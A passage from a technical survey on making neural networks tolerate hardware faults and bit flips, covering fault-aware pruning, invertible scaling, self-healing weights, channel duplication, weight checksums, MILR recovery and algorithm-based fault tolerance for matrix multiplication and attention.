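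The full benefit requires a device that can multiply integers and keep the running total in a wider integer. Some devices store weights as integers but convert them to floating point before multiplying, so the limited range applies only to the stored weights, not to the activations or products.

### Working around a known fault

A permanent fault stays in the same place, so the developer can adapt the network to it. This requires a fault map, a record of which parts of a particular chip are broken.

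Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, studied a 256 × 256 grid of MAC units modelled on Google's TPU, an AI accelerator. In a gate-level simulation, four faulty units reduced a speech-recognition network's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%.

Each weight always goes to the same unit. In a fully connected layer on an N × N grid, where every input feeds every output, the weight from input j to output i goes to

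row = j mod N, column = i mod N

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs is 16 times as wide as the grid in each direction, so each unit handles 16 × 16 = 256 of its weights. Fault-aware pruning (FAP) uses the fault map to find and remove the weights handled by faulty units. FAP+T also retrains the remaining weights, setting the removed ones to zero before training and again after each pass through the data.

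FAP+T needs a bypass that carries the sum around the faulty unit, because a stuck bit at the unit's output corrupts the sum even when a zero is loaded into the unit. The bypass adds about 9% to the area, and FAP+T cannot be used on a finished chip unless the manufacturer has already included it.

With half of the units faulty, FAP+T brought a handwriting and a speech network close to their original accuracy, while AlexNet's accuracy fell by 8%. Retraining AlexNet took about an hour for 25 passes. With a quarter of the units faulty, five passes gave nearly the same accuracy in 12 minutes. At 12 minutes each, retraining for a million faulty chips would take 200,000 hours of computing. Zhang, Gu and colleagues did not consider faults in memory and control logic.

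Stuck bits in the memory that holds the weights allow a similar approach. If the highest bit of a 4-bit number is stuck at 1, the cell can store only 8 to 15, so the nearest possible value to 5 is 8. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) combines rounding to the nearest value a cell can store with an extra penalty in the training loss. A 4-bit version of VGG-13 tolerated up to 20% faulty bits, and a 3-bit version up to 30%. The possible values differ from cell to cell, so this method also needs a map.

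### Making a stuck bit harmless

*Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids the bypass, called invertible scaling and shifting. A bit stuck at 0 does no harm if every value that passes through it already has a 0 in that position. The method adjusts the values so that they do, and reverses the adjustment afterwards.

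Suppose the highest exponent bit is stuck at 0 on a link that carries activations between units. The activation 3 has a 1 in that position, so it arrives as about 6 × 10^-39, which is practically zero. If the largest activation in the block is 8, the chip can divide the whole block by 8 before sending it. The 3 becomes 0.375, which has a 0 in the faulty position and arrives unchanged. Multiplying by a weight of 0.5 gives 0.1875, and multiplying the result by 8 restores the correct product, 1.5.

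For any exponent bit stuck at 0 on this link, the scaled activation is

x̂ = c · x / max|x|

where max|x| is the largest magnitude in the block. The constant c is small enough that every value from −c to c has a 0 in the faulty position. It is 1 for the highest exponent bit and 2^-64 for the next. After the multiplication, the chip multiplies the result by max|x|/c.

Shifting handles a stuck sign bit on a link that carries sums. If the bit always reads "positive", the chip scales the sums to lie between −1 and 1, adds 1 to make them all positive, and subtracts 1 after the faulty link. For a stuck sign bit in a weight register, the chip can swap two rows of the weights so that a weight with the matching sign is stored in the faulty register. It also swaps the corresponding columns of the activations, which leaves the product unchanged. If no weight in the column has the matching sign, the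 chip reverses the signs of the whole column, then reverses the signs of the affected results afterwards.

Accelerators such as the TPU already have units that can do this extra arithmetic. In a hardware simulation, the methods increased execution time by 17.8% on average, and by 13.1% to 22% in individual tests. Scaling and shifting need no training data and don't change what the network computes. But they require control over how the accelerator divides and scales its matrices, which the owner of a closed chip may not have.

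The method also covers the less harmful exponent faults. Ait Alama and colleagues found that exponent bits stuck at 0 mostly made little difference, while the top bit stuck at 1 could reduce VGG16's accuracy from 72.7% to 0.1%. Their overview lists no remedy for exponent bits stuck at 1, although one of their results shows a full recovery from this fault. Scaling alone cannot help with zeros, which ReLU produces in large numbers, because a scaled zero is still zero.

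Fine-tuning the network on a healthy machine that simulates the faulty chip can compensate for faults in the fraction. With 1,000 training examples, it raised LeNet's accuracy from about 57% to 63%, close to the original 63.9%.

FAP+T needs the fault map to determine which weights to remove, and invertible scaling needs it to determine c and where to apply c. Ait Alama and colleagues rely on a self-test built into the chip to find the faulty link and the stuck bit. A buyer may not have access to such a test or its results. The map also goes out of date when the chip develops a new fault, and it cannot help with transient faults. An intermittent fault may not show up during the test.

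### A network that repairs its weights

Ma and Bloom's self-healing network, published in October 2026, corrects flipped bits without a fault map or a second copy of the weights. It runs on an ordinary processor and stores the weights as 8-bit integers.

The network learns to arrange its weights in a pattern that makes errors stand out. Training adds a penalty whenever more than 5% of the weights' signal, measured as squared values, lies outside a pattern made of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. Most healthy rows of weights then form a fairly smooth curve, and a large error appears as a sudden jump. The processor can calculate the waves when it needs them instead of storing them in memory, where they could be corrupted.

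During operation, the network repairs each row in four steps:

1. It approximates the row t with the 32 waves.
2. It compares each weight with the approximation, using the score s_i = (t_i − approximation_i)² / max|t|².
3. If the highest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the average, it marks the weights with high scores as damaged.
4. It makes a new approximation without the damaged weights and uses it to replace them.

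The second approximation is needed because the error distorted the first. The network repairs its sums in the same way before applying the activation function, which catches some errors that the weight check missed.

Ma and Bloom tested six small networks that predict numbers, such as house prices and the remaining life of a jet engine. They measured how much damage each network could accumulate before its error rose a given amount above its starting level.

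| Allowed rise in error | Damage tolerated with SECDED | Damage tolerated with self-healing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

The figures are medians relative to an unprotected network. Fault-aware training contributed part of the gain. Ma and Bloom switched off the repairs in the same trained networks and found that the repairs accounted for a 23% reduction in excess error. The complete method reduced excess error by an average of 14% compared with networks that had only fault-aware training, but did not reduce it on one of the six tasks.

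SECDED did better while damage was light, because most damaged words then had only one flipped bit. At the 5% level, self-healing did better when a third of particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits, as Ma and Bloom assumed, but SECDED did better when only a tenth did.

Calculating the waves takes time, and a network that repairs its weights once every 256 inferences needs about 2.5 times as much arithmetic for single inputs. Repairing them at every inference would take about 130 times as much. The special training also raised the error when no faults were present by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on one task. Using the method on an existing network requires retraining it from scratch.

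Ma and Bloom simulated all the flips and did not test repeated cycles of damage and repair. The need for such strong protection is also uncertain. Using a rate of 10^-6 flips per bit per day from satellite observations published in 2002, they estimate that their most sensitive network would reach the 5% limit after 1.7 years in low Earth orbit without protection. At the rate Tedeschi and colleagues cite for the same region, the same network would take about 3,500 years.

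### What the user must have

The methods require very different amounts of access, data and training.

| Method | Access to the network | Data | Training | Required of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Structure | Sample inputs | None | Minimum and maximum operations |
| FT-ClipAct | Structure, plus weights for fault tests | A few labelled examples | None | Comparison with a threshold |
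| FitAct | Structure and weights | Labelled training set | Bounds only, 1 to 21 minutes in tests | Exponential function, memory for bounds |
| LogClip | Structure and weights | Labelled training set | Full | Logarithm |
| Fault-aware training | Weights | Labelled training set | Full or extended | Nothing special |
| FTT-NAS | A new network | Labelled training set | Search, then full training | Support for the chosen layers |
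| Weight rescaling with fine-tuning | Weights | Labelled examples | Repeated fine-tuning | Nothing special |
| Quantization after training | Weights | Sample inputs | Often none | Integer arithmetic |
| FAP+T | Weights | Labelled training set | Once per faulty chip | Fault map and bypass |
| Invertible scaling and shifting | How the chip runs each layer | None | None | Fault map and programmable scaling |
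| Self-healing network | Structure and weights | Labelled training set | Full | Spare computing time |

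## How can a network carry spare copies and correct itself?

A bound on an activation limits an error but cannot restore the right value. Restoring it requires a second source, such as a spare copy of the weights. Copying a whole network doubles the memory it uses and can nearly double its running time, so Ahmadilivani and colleagues copy only the channels where errors are most likely to change the answer.

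### Choosing the channels to copy

They rank channels with a formula adapted from HarDNN, an earlier method for finding the sensitive parts of a CNN. For one input image, the vulnerability of a channel is

V = Σ_{i≠t} [ Σ_{w in channel} (∂(Z_i − Z_t)/∂w)² ] / (Z_i − Z_t)²

Z_i is the network's score for class i, t is the highest-scoring class, and w stands for each of the channel's weights in turn. The derivative ∂(Z_i − Z_t)/∂w measures how fast the gap between the scores of class i and the top class changes with w. In a fully connected layer, each neuron counts as a channel.

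The answer changes when some other class closes its gap to the top. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, the smallest overall change to the channel's weights that could close the gap for class i would have the length

d_i = |Z_i − Z_t| / √( Σ_w (∂(Z_i − Z_t)/∂w)² )

Each term of V is then 1/d_i², so a channel gets a high value if a small change to its weights could alter the predicted class.

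Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", and a channel has two weights. The derivatives of the dog-cat gap with respect to those weights are 0.5 and 1, and those of the bird-cat gap are 2 and 0.

- dog: (0.5² + 1²) / 1² = 1.25
- bird: (2² + 0²) / 4² = 0.25

V is 1.5, and most of it comes from "dog", whose score is close to the top.

The formula uses only derivatives, so computing it is much faster than simulating faults in every channel. Like other gradient rankings, it only roughly predicts the effects of large errors, and its results depend on the images used to compute it.

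### The correction layer

A copied channel has two filters with the same weights, which produce two grids of activations. After every layer with weights, a correction layer compares the two grids position by position and passes a single grid on, so the next layer needs no changes. The correction layer stores the lowest and highest values that each channel produced on the training data, and follows these rules:

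- It replaces NaN with 0.
- If both copies are in range but differ, it passes on the smaller value.
- If only one copy is in range, it passes on that one.
- If neither copy is in range, it passes on 0.
- If a channel has no copy, it replaces any value outside the range with 0.

Every output of the final layer has a copy, because an error there changes a class score directly.

Ahmadilivani's doctoral thesis illustrates the rules with a filter whose weights are 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5. With inputs 3, 1, 0 and 5, the correct output is −1, and the channel's normal range is −1.5 to 4.7. The table applies the rules to four pairs of outputs, each caused by bit flips in the weight 0.3.

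| What happens to the two copies of 0.3 | Outputs | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| One becomes 1.0 × 10^38 | −1 and 3.1 × 10^38 | −1 (correct) |
| One becomes 1.2 | −1 and 1.7 | −1 (correct) |
| One becomes 0.15 | −1 and −1.45 | −1.45 (wrong) |
| One becomes 1.0 × 10^38, the other −0.3 | 3.1 × 10^38 and −2.8 | 0 (wrong) |

Choosing the smaller value is a heuristic, which Ahmadilivani and colleagues justify by noting that CNNs tolerate small numbers better than large ones. The rule picks the lower number, which may not be the one closer to zero. When both copies are in range but one is wrong, the rule restores the correct value unless the error lowered it, in which case the wrong value is kept. This usually weakens the signal, which tends to be less harmful than exaggerating it.

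The NaN rule can make the layer discard a correct copy. Suppose one copy holds the correct value, 3, and the other is NaN. If the layer replaces NaN with 0 before comparing the copies, it compares 3 with 0 and passes on 0. Treating NaN as out of range would have kept the 3.

### Other ways to combine two copies

*FT-DeepNets* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had already copied selected filters on an unmodified GPU and on NVIDIA's Xavier, a small computer used in cars. It averages the two copies, which halves an error instead of removing it. This is reasonable for the faults studied, which set values to zero, but if a fault changed −1 to 3.1 × 10^38 in one copy, the average would still be about 1.55 × 10^38.

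One version of the method averages the weights and then runs a single convolution, while the other runs two convolutions and averages the results. If only the weights are wrong, both give the same answer, because a convolution is a weighted sum. The version with two convolutions also halves errors that arise in the activations, but it needs more memory and computation.

*Enhancing Fault Resilience of QNNs by Selective Neuron Splitting* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) replaces a critical neuron with two neurons, each with the original incoming weights and bias halved. Each produces half the original activation. Both keep the original outgoing weights, so the next layer computes the same sum as before.

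The activations are 8-bit integers, and halving them leaves the highest bit after the sign unused. A small correction unit combines the two halves with a bitwise AND, which gives 1 only where both have a 1, and then sets the unused bit to 0. For an activation of 40, each half is 20, or 00010100. If a flip turns one half into 00110100 (52), the AND restores 20, but if a flip turns it into 00000100 (4), the AND wrongly gives 4. The researchers accept this error because they found that flips from 0 to 1 do much more harm than flips from 1 to 0.

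Each test of the method flipped one bit in the output of one random neuron and ran the whole test set. In AlexNet, splitting the most critical 0.6% of neurons cut the average accuracy loss to 1.56%, less than a third of the loss without protection. Triplicating the same neurons gave similar results but added twice as many neurons as splitting them. The correction unit is a new circuit, and the accelerator's controller has to know which neurons to send to it, so the owner of a fixed chip cannot use the method as designed.

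### How much did the copies help?

Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested the same three classifiers with channel duplication in the same way as the unprotected versions, except that bit flips could also hit the correction layer's bounds. AlexNet and VGG-11 classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and VGG-16 classified pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

The first experiment compared duplication with triplication, without applying the recorded ranges to channels that had no copy. If all three copies of a triplicated channel differ, the voter passes on the smallest value. In AlexNet at a bit error rate of 10^-4, duplicating every channel preserved accuracy about as well as triplicating them. Duplication increased memory use by 100% instead of 200%, and running time rose by up to 83%.

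The high BER probably explains much of this result. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 input channels has 576 weights, or 18,432 bits, so at a BER of 10^-4 each copy contains 1.8 flips on average. The chance that at least two of three copies are undamaged is only about 7%. Some flips are too small to affect the output, but the voter will often receive three different values and output the smallest, much as the correction layer does with two. If faults were rare enough to damage only one copy, triplication would restore the exact value and duplication might not, though the loss of accuracy would probably be small either way.

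Copying 90% or even 95% of the channels was not enough, because a few enormous values from unprotected channels could still corrupt the output. The researchers therefore applied the recorded ranges to every channel. With the ranges alone, accuracy fell by less than 4%, even at the BERs in the table.

| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BER | 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Flips in the original parameters (approx.) | 69,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 |
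| Relative cut in the accuracy drop from copying 15% of channels | 17% | 38% | 24% |
| The same cut in percentage points, judging by the plots | at most 0.6 | at most 1.2 | at most 0.5 |

The ranges therefore provided most of the protection. The unprotected networks had already lost about a quarter or more of their accuracy at far lower bit error rates, whereas copying 15% of the channels recovered roughly one percentage point at best. Copies might help more in the worst runs, but the paper reports only averages.

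The ranges increased the running time by at most 11.4%, and copying 15% of the channels added another 6.7% to 12%. Together they slowed the three networks by roughly 16% to 19%.

The correction layer runs on the same faulty chip as the rest of the network. It is less exposed to transient faults because it makes only a few comparisons per activation, while the filter described above needs 576 MACs. But nothing checks the correction layer's results. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of an upper bound turns 4.7 into practically zero, and the layer then wipes out almost every positive activation in that channel, including both copies. The tests allowed for such flips but would have produced few, since the 1,024 bounds in a 512-channel layer receive about one bit flip in every three runs at a BER of 10^-5.

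The copies also have to survive compilation, since some compilers merge identical calculations.

### Removing the least vulnerable channels

To recover the lost time, Ahmadilivani and colleagues also use the vulnerability formula to shrink the network. They remove the channels with the lowest V, briefly retrain the smaller network, and then add copies and correction layers. In AlexNet, choosing channels by V preserved accuracy better than the usual method of removing those with the smallest weights.

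| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional channels removed | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Fully connected neurons removed | 80% | 35% | 15% |
| Parameters left before adding copies | 16% | 85% | 83% |
| Fault-free accuracy before pruning | 73.15% | 92.85% | 73.20% |
| Fault-free accuracy after pruning | 72.38% | 91.96% | 72.40% |
| Speed gain over the protected, unpruned network | 24% | 1% | 4.7% |

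Pruning fully offset the time added by protection only in AlexNet, which ran 6% faster than the original after both changes. The two VGG networks were still more than 10% slower than their originals. AlexNet had many spare neurons, which could have been removed without adding protection. The protected AlexNet takes about 6% longer than an equally pruned but unprotected one.

Pruning also made the protected networks more tolerant of faults, presumably in part because fewer bits flip in a smaller network at the same BER. But pruning lowered each network's accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points even without faults. For AlexNet and VGG-16, that loss is larger than the gain from copying 15% of the channels when thousands of bits flipped.

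Ahmadilivani later released SentinelNN, an open-source tool that combines pruning and copying with a newer vulnerability measure. The tool replaces the separate range for each channel with one Ranger bound per layer. Pruning reduced accuracy more in its tests. Removing 5% of VGG-19's channels lowered the network's accuracy without faults from 73.87% to 70%.

### Checking the stored weights

Detecting a changed weight by keeping copies takes a lot of resources. The simplest alternative is to record the lowest and highest weight in the network and look for weights outside that range. Ahmadilivani did this for three small LSTM networks that detect abnormal walking. Before an inference, the software compares every weight with the two limits and sets any weight outside them to zero. With this check, the networks met their accuracy targets at bit error rates 10 to 20 times higher than without it.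 How often the check runs depends on the application.

A parity bit can catch a wrong weight that a range check misses because its size is still normal. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017), the parity bit replaces the least significant bit of each 16-bit weight, so it takes no extra memory. It is set to make the number of 1s even, and if the software later finds an odd number, it sets the weight to zero. But parity misses two flips in the same weight, and it cannot recover the correct value. Ponader, Kundu and Solihin note in *MILR* (2020) that setting bad weights to zero reduced the loss of accuracy, but that the loss was still significant at higher error rates.

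### Hiding a stronger code in the weights

With more check bits, software can repair a weight instead of discarding it. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, hide these bits in layers that hardly need their low-order bits. They first flip bits in one layer at a time to find the most sensitive layers, then protect only the top bits of the weights in those layers. Their stronger code works as follows for 8-bit weights:

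1. It takes the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in all.
2. It computes 88 check bits, which allow it to correct up to 12 errors.
3. It hides the check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, changing each weight there by at most one small step.
4. When the program reads the weights, it extracts the check bits and repairs the top bits.

A secret key determines where the check bits go and which weights share a group. This makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate more than 12 flips in one group.

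The method needs no extra memory or retraining. ResNet-18 kept 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 6% of the bits in its protected layers flipped. Across 20 vision and language models, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal at bit error rates up to 12%.

These results assume that errors hit only the protected layers, not the layers holding the check bits. At a BER of 12%, 48 bits contain about six errors on average, well within the 12 that the code can correct. If the 88 check bits had errors at the same rate, the total would average 16, and the code would fail in more than four groups out of five. The assumption is reasonable for an attack on the most sensitive layers, but not for radiation or low voltage, which can affect the whole memory.

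### Sums over groups of weights

A checksum covers many weights at once. The software adds up a group of weights, stores the sum, and later adds them up again. If the two sums differ, there is an error, but the checksum doesn't show where it is.

*RADAR* (2021) is a method for detecting deliberate bit flips, including some that a plain sum would miss. If the highest bit of one 8-bit weight flips from 0 to 1 and that of another flips from 1 to 0, the first weight falls by 128 and the second rises by 128, so the sum stays the same. *RADAR* uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, so the two changes may no longer cancel. It also puts neighbouring weights in different groups. With 128 weights in eight groups, for example, the first group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. This spacing also helps with natural faults that damage neighbouring weights.

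The checksum can also be part of the weights. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained layer slightly so that certain sums of its weights are zero. Suppose one input feeds three neurons through the weights 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, which add up to zero. The neurons' outputs before the activation function then add up to zero, whatever the input. For an input of 2, they are 1, −0.4 and −0.6. If the weight 0.5 becomes 1.0, the first output becomes 2 and the total becomes 1, which reveals the error.

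This check runs on a layer's output during inference, so it can detect errors in the arithmetic as well as in the stored weights. Only when it fails does the software solve an optimisation problem to find the smallest set of changes that would make all the sums zero again:

minimise Σ |E_ij|, subject to every required sum of (H̃ − E) being zero

Subtracting E, the estimated error in each weight, from H̃, the layer's damaged weight matrix, repairs the weights. This repair takes longer than decoding an ordinary error-correcting code (ECC).

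Lu and colleagues tested the method on the first layer of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and it handled up to 210 wrong weights out of 200,704. The errors they added were mostly between −4 and 4, so the test did not cover the very large values that an exponent flip can cause.

### Recovering a layer from its inputs and outputs

Ponader and colleagues recover lost weights by algebra. If a layer's inputs and correct outputs are known, its weights are the unknowns in a system of equations. Suppose a neuron has two weights, and the device has stored its correct output for two pairs of inputs:

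- inputs 1 and 2: w₁ + 2w₂ = 1
- inputs 2 and 1: 2w₁ + w₂ = 1.25

The only solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.25, however badly the stored weights were damaged.

The MILR software keeps known outputs on a disk or in other reliable storage. To save space, it generates many of the inputs from a stored random seed and works out others by running neighbouring layers forwards or backwards. It feeds test inputs through each layer at intervals set by the user and compares a few outputs with the stored ones. If a layer fails this check, MILR solves for its weights and overwrites the damaged ones.

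Large convolutional layers can have more weights than MILR has equations to solve for them. For these layers, MILR stores short checksums for groups of four weights along the rows and columns of the weight array. A wrong weight lies where a row group that fails its checksum crosses a column group that also fails, so MILR has to solve only for the weights at those crossings.

In a small CIFAR-10 network at a bit error rate of 5 × 10^-4, MILR preserved 80.2% of the normal accuracy, compared with 16.9% for SECDED. With both, the network kept its full accuracy. SECDED repaired most of the single flips, which left fewer damaged layers for MILR to repair. This helps because MILR can reliably repair only one damaged layer between two stored checkpoints. MILR also missed some damaged layers in about a third of the tests on this network, although accuracy nearly always returned to within 1% of normal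 in those cases.

One MILR check takes 10 to 18 milliseconds, about as long as classifying a single image, so running it before every inference would roughly double the time per image. If the check runs once every 100 inferences, a damaged weight affects about 50 answers on average before MILR finds it.

MILR needed 1.51 MB of storage for the small CIFAR-10 network, compared with 2.79 MB for a backup copy of the weights. But for a handwriting network it needed 6.81 MB, slightly more than the backup's 6.68 MB. A backup also restores the exact weights, whereas the weights MILR recovers contain small rounding errors. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe combining a checksum with a full copy of the model as highly effective, but say it takes prohibitive amounts of memory and computing. The memory use is a problem mainly when the copy is held in working memory. Many devices already keep the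 network in flash memory or on a disk and load it at start-up, so they could store checksums with it and reload any part that fails its check.

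## What can software below the model do on an unchanged chip?

The owner of a GPU can often replace its kernels, the programs that carry out the network's operations, with ones that check their own results, without changing the chip's circuits. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), a way to check matrix multiplication with little extra computation.

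### Checking a product with sums

The product of the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

To check the columns of C, the kernel adds up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies this extra row by B:

- 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
- 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The columns of C must have the same sums. For the rows of C, the kernel adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by this extra column:

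- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a fault turns 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72 and the second row to 101 instead of 93. The error is where that column and row cross. Both sums are 8 too high, so subtracting 8 restores the 50.

A kernel that only needs to detect errors can multiply the two sets of sums pairwise and add the products, 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, then compare the result with the sum of all entries in C. This takes less work but misses errors that cancel each other out.

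| What happens to C | Column sums | Row sums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62, 72 | 41, 93 | 134 |
| 50 becomes 58 | 62, 80 | 41, 101 | 142 |
| 50 becomes 58 and 22 becomes 14 | 62, 72 | 33, 101 | 134 |
| The two rows change places | 62, 72 | 93, 41 | 134 |

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the row and column checks add only two million. For the 2 × 2 matrices above, the checks double the multiplications from 8 to 16.

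The kernel can detect a corrupted weight only if it uses sums computed before the weight changed. Suppose B holds a layer's weights, and the 7 has already flipped to 3 in memory. If the kernel adds up the rows of B now, the sums will agree with the wrong product. If it uses sums saved while the weights were intact, it will find that the first row of C adds up to 33 instead of 41. Weights stay the same between inferences, so a developer can compute their sums once and store them.

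### Why rounding hides small errors

Even on healthy hardware, a checksum can differ from the sum of the entries it checks, because the computer rounds the two separately. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits, and the exact entries in a row are 4.34 and 5.04. The machine stores 4.3 and 5.0, which add up to 9.3, but rounds the checksum of 9.38 to 9.4. The check therefore has to tolerate a difference of 0.1 to avoid false alarms. A fault that turns 5.0 into 5.1 then goes undetected, and in this case even makes the two totals match.

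Integer networks avoid this problem because integer sums are exact as long as they fit in the format. For floating-point numbers, the traditional tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of one operation. This formula is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) gives K × u as about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits.

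Khosla therefore measured the rounding differences in about 80 million rows on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the finished matrix products.

| Bit that flips | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% |
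| Lowest three fraction bits | 0% |

The matrices were 4,096 × 4,096 and held random numbers between −1 and 1, so a typical output was about 21 in size. The check tolerates errors of up to about 13, so it misses an exponent flip that shrinks an output of 10 to almost nothing. Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90% of exponent flips, but the check detected 76%.

Results from faulty hardware are even less encouraging. Khosla reports that Jeffrey Ma and colleagues tried 32-bit checksums on 15 faulty production machines and got no alarm on 14 of them. They suggested that the errors were too small, relative to the matrices, to stand out from rounding. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* also reports that some corruptions in a simulated GPU replaced values with zero, which a checksum easily misses when the lost value is small.

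A kernel can use a much tighter tolerance if it checks the outputs before rounding them to 16 bits. The matrix units in current GPUs take 16-bit inputs but usually keep the running totals in 32 bits. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) estimates that a check on the 32-bit totals can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check on the rounded outputs can. Only the kernel handles those totals, so the developer has to be able to change the kernel.

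V-ABFT computes its tolerance from the largest, smallest and average values in the matrices, plus a constant that the developer measures for each type of chip and number format. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. With 16-bit outputs, it caught every bit flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20% of those in the lowest. Khosla's figure of 83% for the top four bits comes from different matrices and a different tolerance, so the two results do not show which method is better.

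*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) explores a simpler check based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An output cannot be larger than the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B. In the worked product, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so the output can be at most 50. This limit rules out a faulty output of 58 but not one of 42. The paper reports that its norm-based check detected faults about as well as V-ABFT in the language models tested, with substantially lower overhead.

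### Cheaper checks for image classifiers

Early work on ABFT for neural networks dealt mainly with convolutions. A library can turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication and check that, but the matrices are often small or oddly shaped. Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020) found in *FT-CNN* that the standard check made four networks 28% to 61% slower. The check also does not apply to other ways of computing a convolution, such as Winograd.

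They used a property that holds however the library computes the convolution. If D is an image and W₁ and W₂ are filters, then

D ⊗ W₁ + D ⊗ W₂ = D ⊗ (W₁ + W₂)

where ⊗ stands for convolution. The same is true when adding images. The software can therefore add up all the images in a batch, add up all the filters, convolve the two sums, and compare the result with the sum of all the outputs. With 64 images and 64 filters, this adds one small convolution to the existing 4,096. If the results disagree, the software uses more expensive checksums to find and correct the error.

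Zhao and colleagues assumed at most one fault per convolution and simulated it by corrupting a row or column of the layer's output. They recommend recomputing a layer if it has several faults.

On a GPU, the time a check adds depends on whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits the layer's speed. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, determine this from the layer's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte moved to or from memory. The T4 GPU can perform 203 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. If a layer's intensity is below 203, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time and can do extra arithmetic while adding almost no time. Layer intensities in ResNet-50 range from 1 to 511.

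For layers limited by memory speed, each thread (a small task that a GPU runs in parallel with many others) checks its own piece of the product, using numbers it has already loaded. This repeats some of the summing but needs no extra memory traffic. For the other layers, one check on the whole product needs less arithmetic. Before deployment, the software times both versions of each layer and keeps the faster one. Choosing a version for each layer cut the overhead from 17% to 4.6% in a small video-analysis network.

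Kosaian and Rashmi measured only running time, not how many errors the checks caught. They assumed that ECC protects memory and that the control logic works. The threads compute the weight sums during the multiplication, so the checks would not detect a weight that was already wrong.

### Checks inside attention

Language models spend much of their time on attention, which combines information from different tokens. The model multiplies two matrices, called queries and keys, to get a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of its row, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 in each row. The model then multiplies these weights by a third matrix, the values.

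Fast implementations compute attention in one fused kernel and never write the full table of scores to memory. A separate checking program would have to split that kernel. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *FT-Transformer* on an NVIDIA A100, and the split version ran out of memory on inputs of 16,000 tokens. They therefore built the checks into the fused kernel, which made protected attention 3.7 to 7.6 times faster on average, depending on model size.

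Ordinary checksums work for the two multiplications but not for the exponentials, because e^1 + e^2 does not equal e^3. Since e^1 × e^2 does, the kernel can take the exponential of the scores' checksum and compare it with the product of the individual exponentials.

Dai and colleagues check only that the sum of each row lies between a minimum and a maximum. An error within these limits scales all the attention weights in the row by the same factor, so the same tokens still have the largest weights.

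The checks need careful tuning. For the matrix products, a tolerance below 0.4 caused false alarms and one above 0.5 missed errors, so the researchers chose 0.48. The softmax check detected about 97% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

### Ignoring harmless errors

A network can tolerate many of the errors that a checksum detects, and correcting them wastes time and energy. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore corrects errors only when they are likely to affect the model's answers. It compares the checksums column by column, ignores small differences, and counts the large ones. If the count exceeds a limit, the accelerator repeats the multiplication.

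The limits differ between parts of the model. Some layers feed into a normalisation step, which rescales a group of activations by their average size and spread. One huge error distorts all the other activations in the group, so the computation must be repeated after even a few large errors. In other layers, occasional large errors and frequent tiny ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did a lot. Errors were also more harmful while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating the answer, so it makes sense to concentrate checks on the first token.

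ReaLM requires a modified chip, with an extra row or column of processing elements, some adders, and a small circuit that counts errors. Xie and colleagues designed it for accelerators that save energy by running at a low voltage, which causes timing errors. In one layer of the language model OPT-1.3B, low voltage raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. ReaLM used 23% less energy than earlier methods. The simulations left out memory errors and permanent faults.

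A kernel could apply the same rule to its own checksums, at least in an integer network like the ones Xie and colleagues tested, but they evaluated only the circuit.

| Method | Runs on an unmodified chip | Overhead | Errors caught in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
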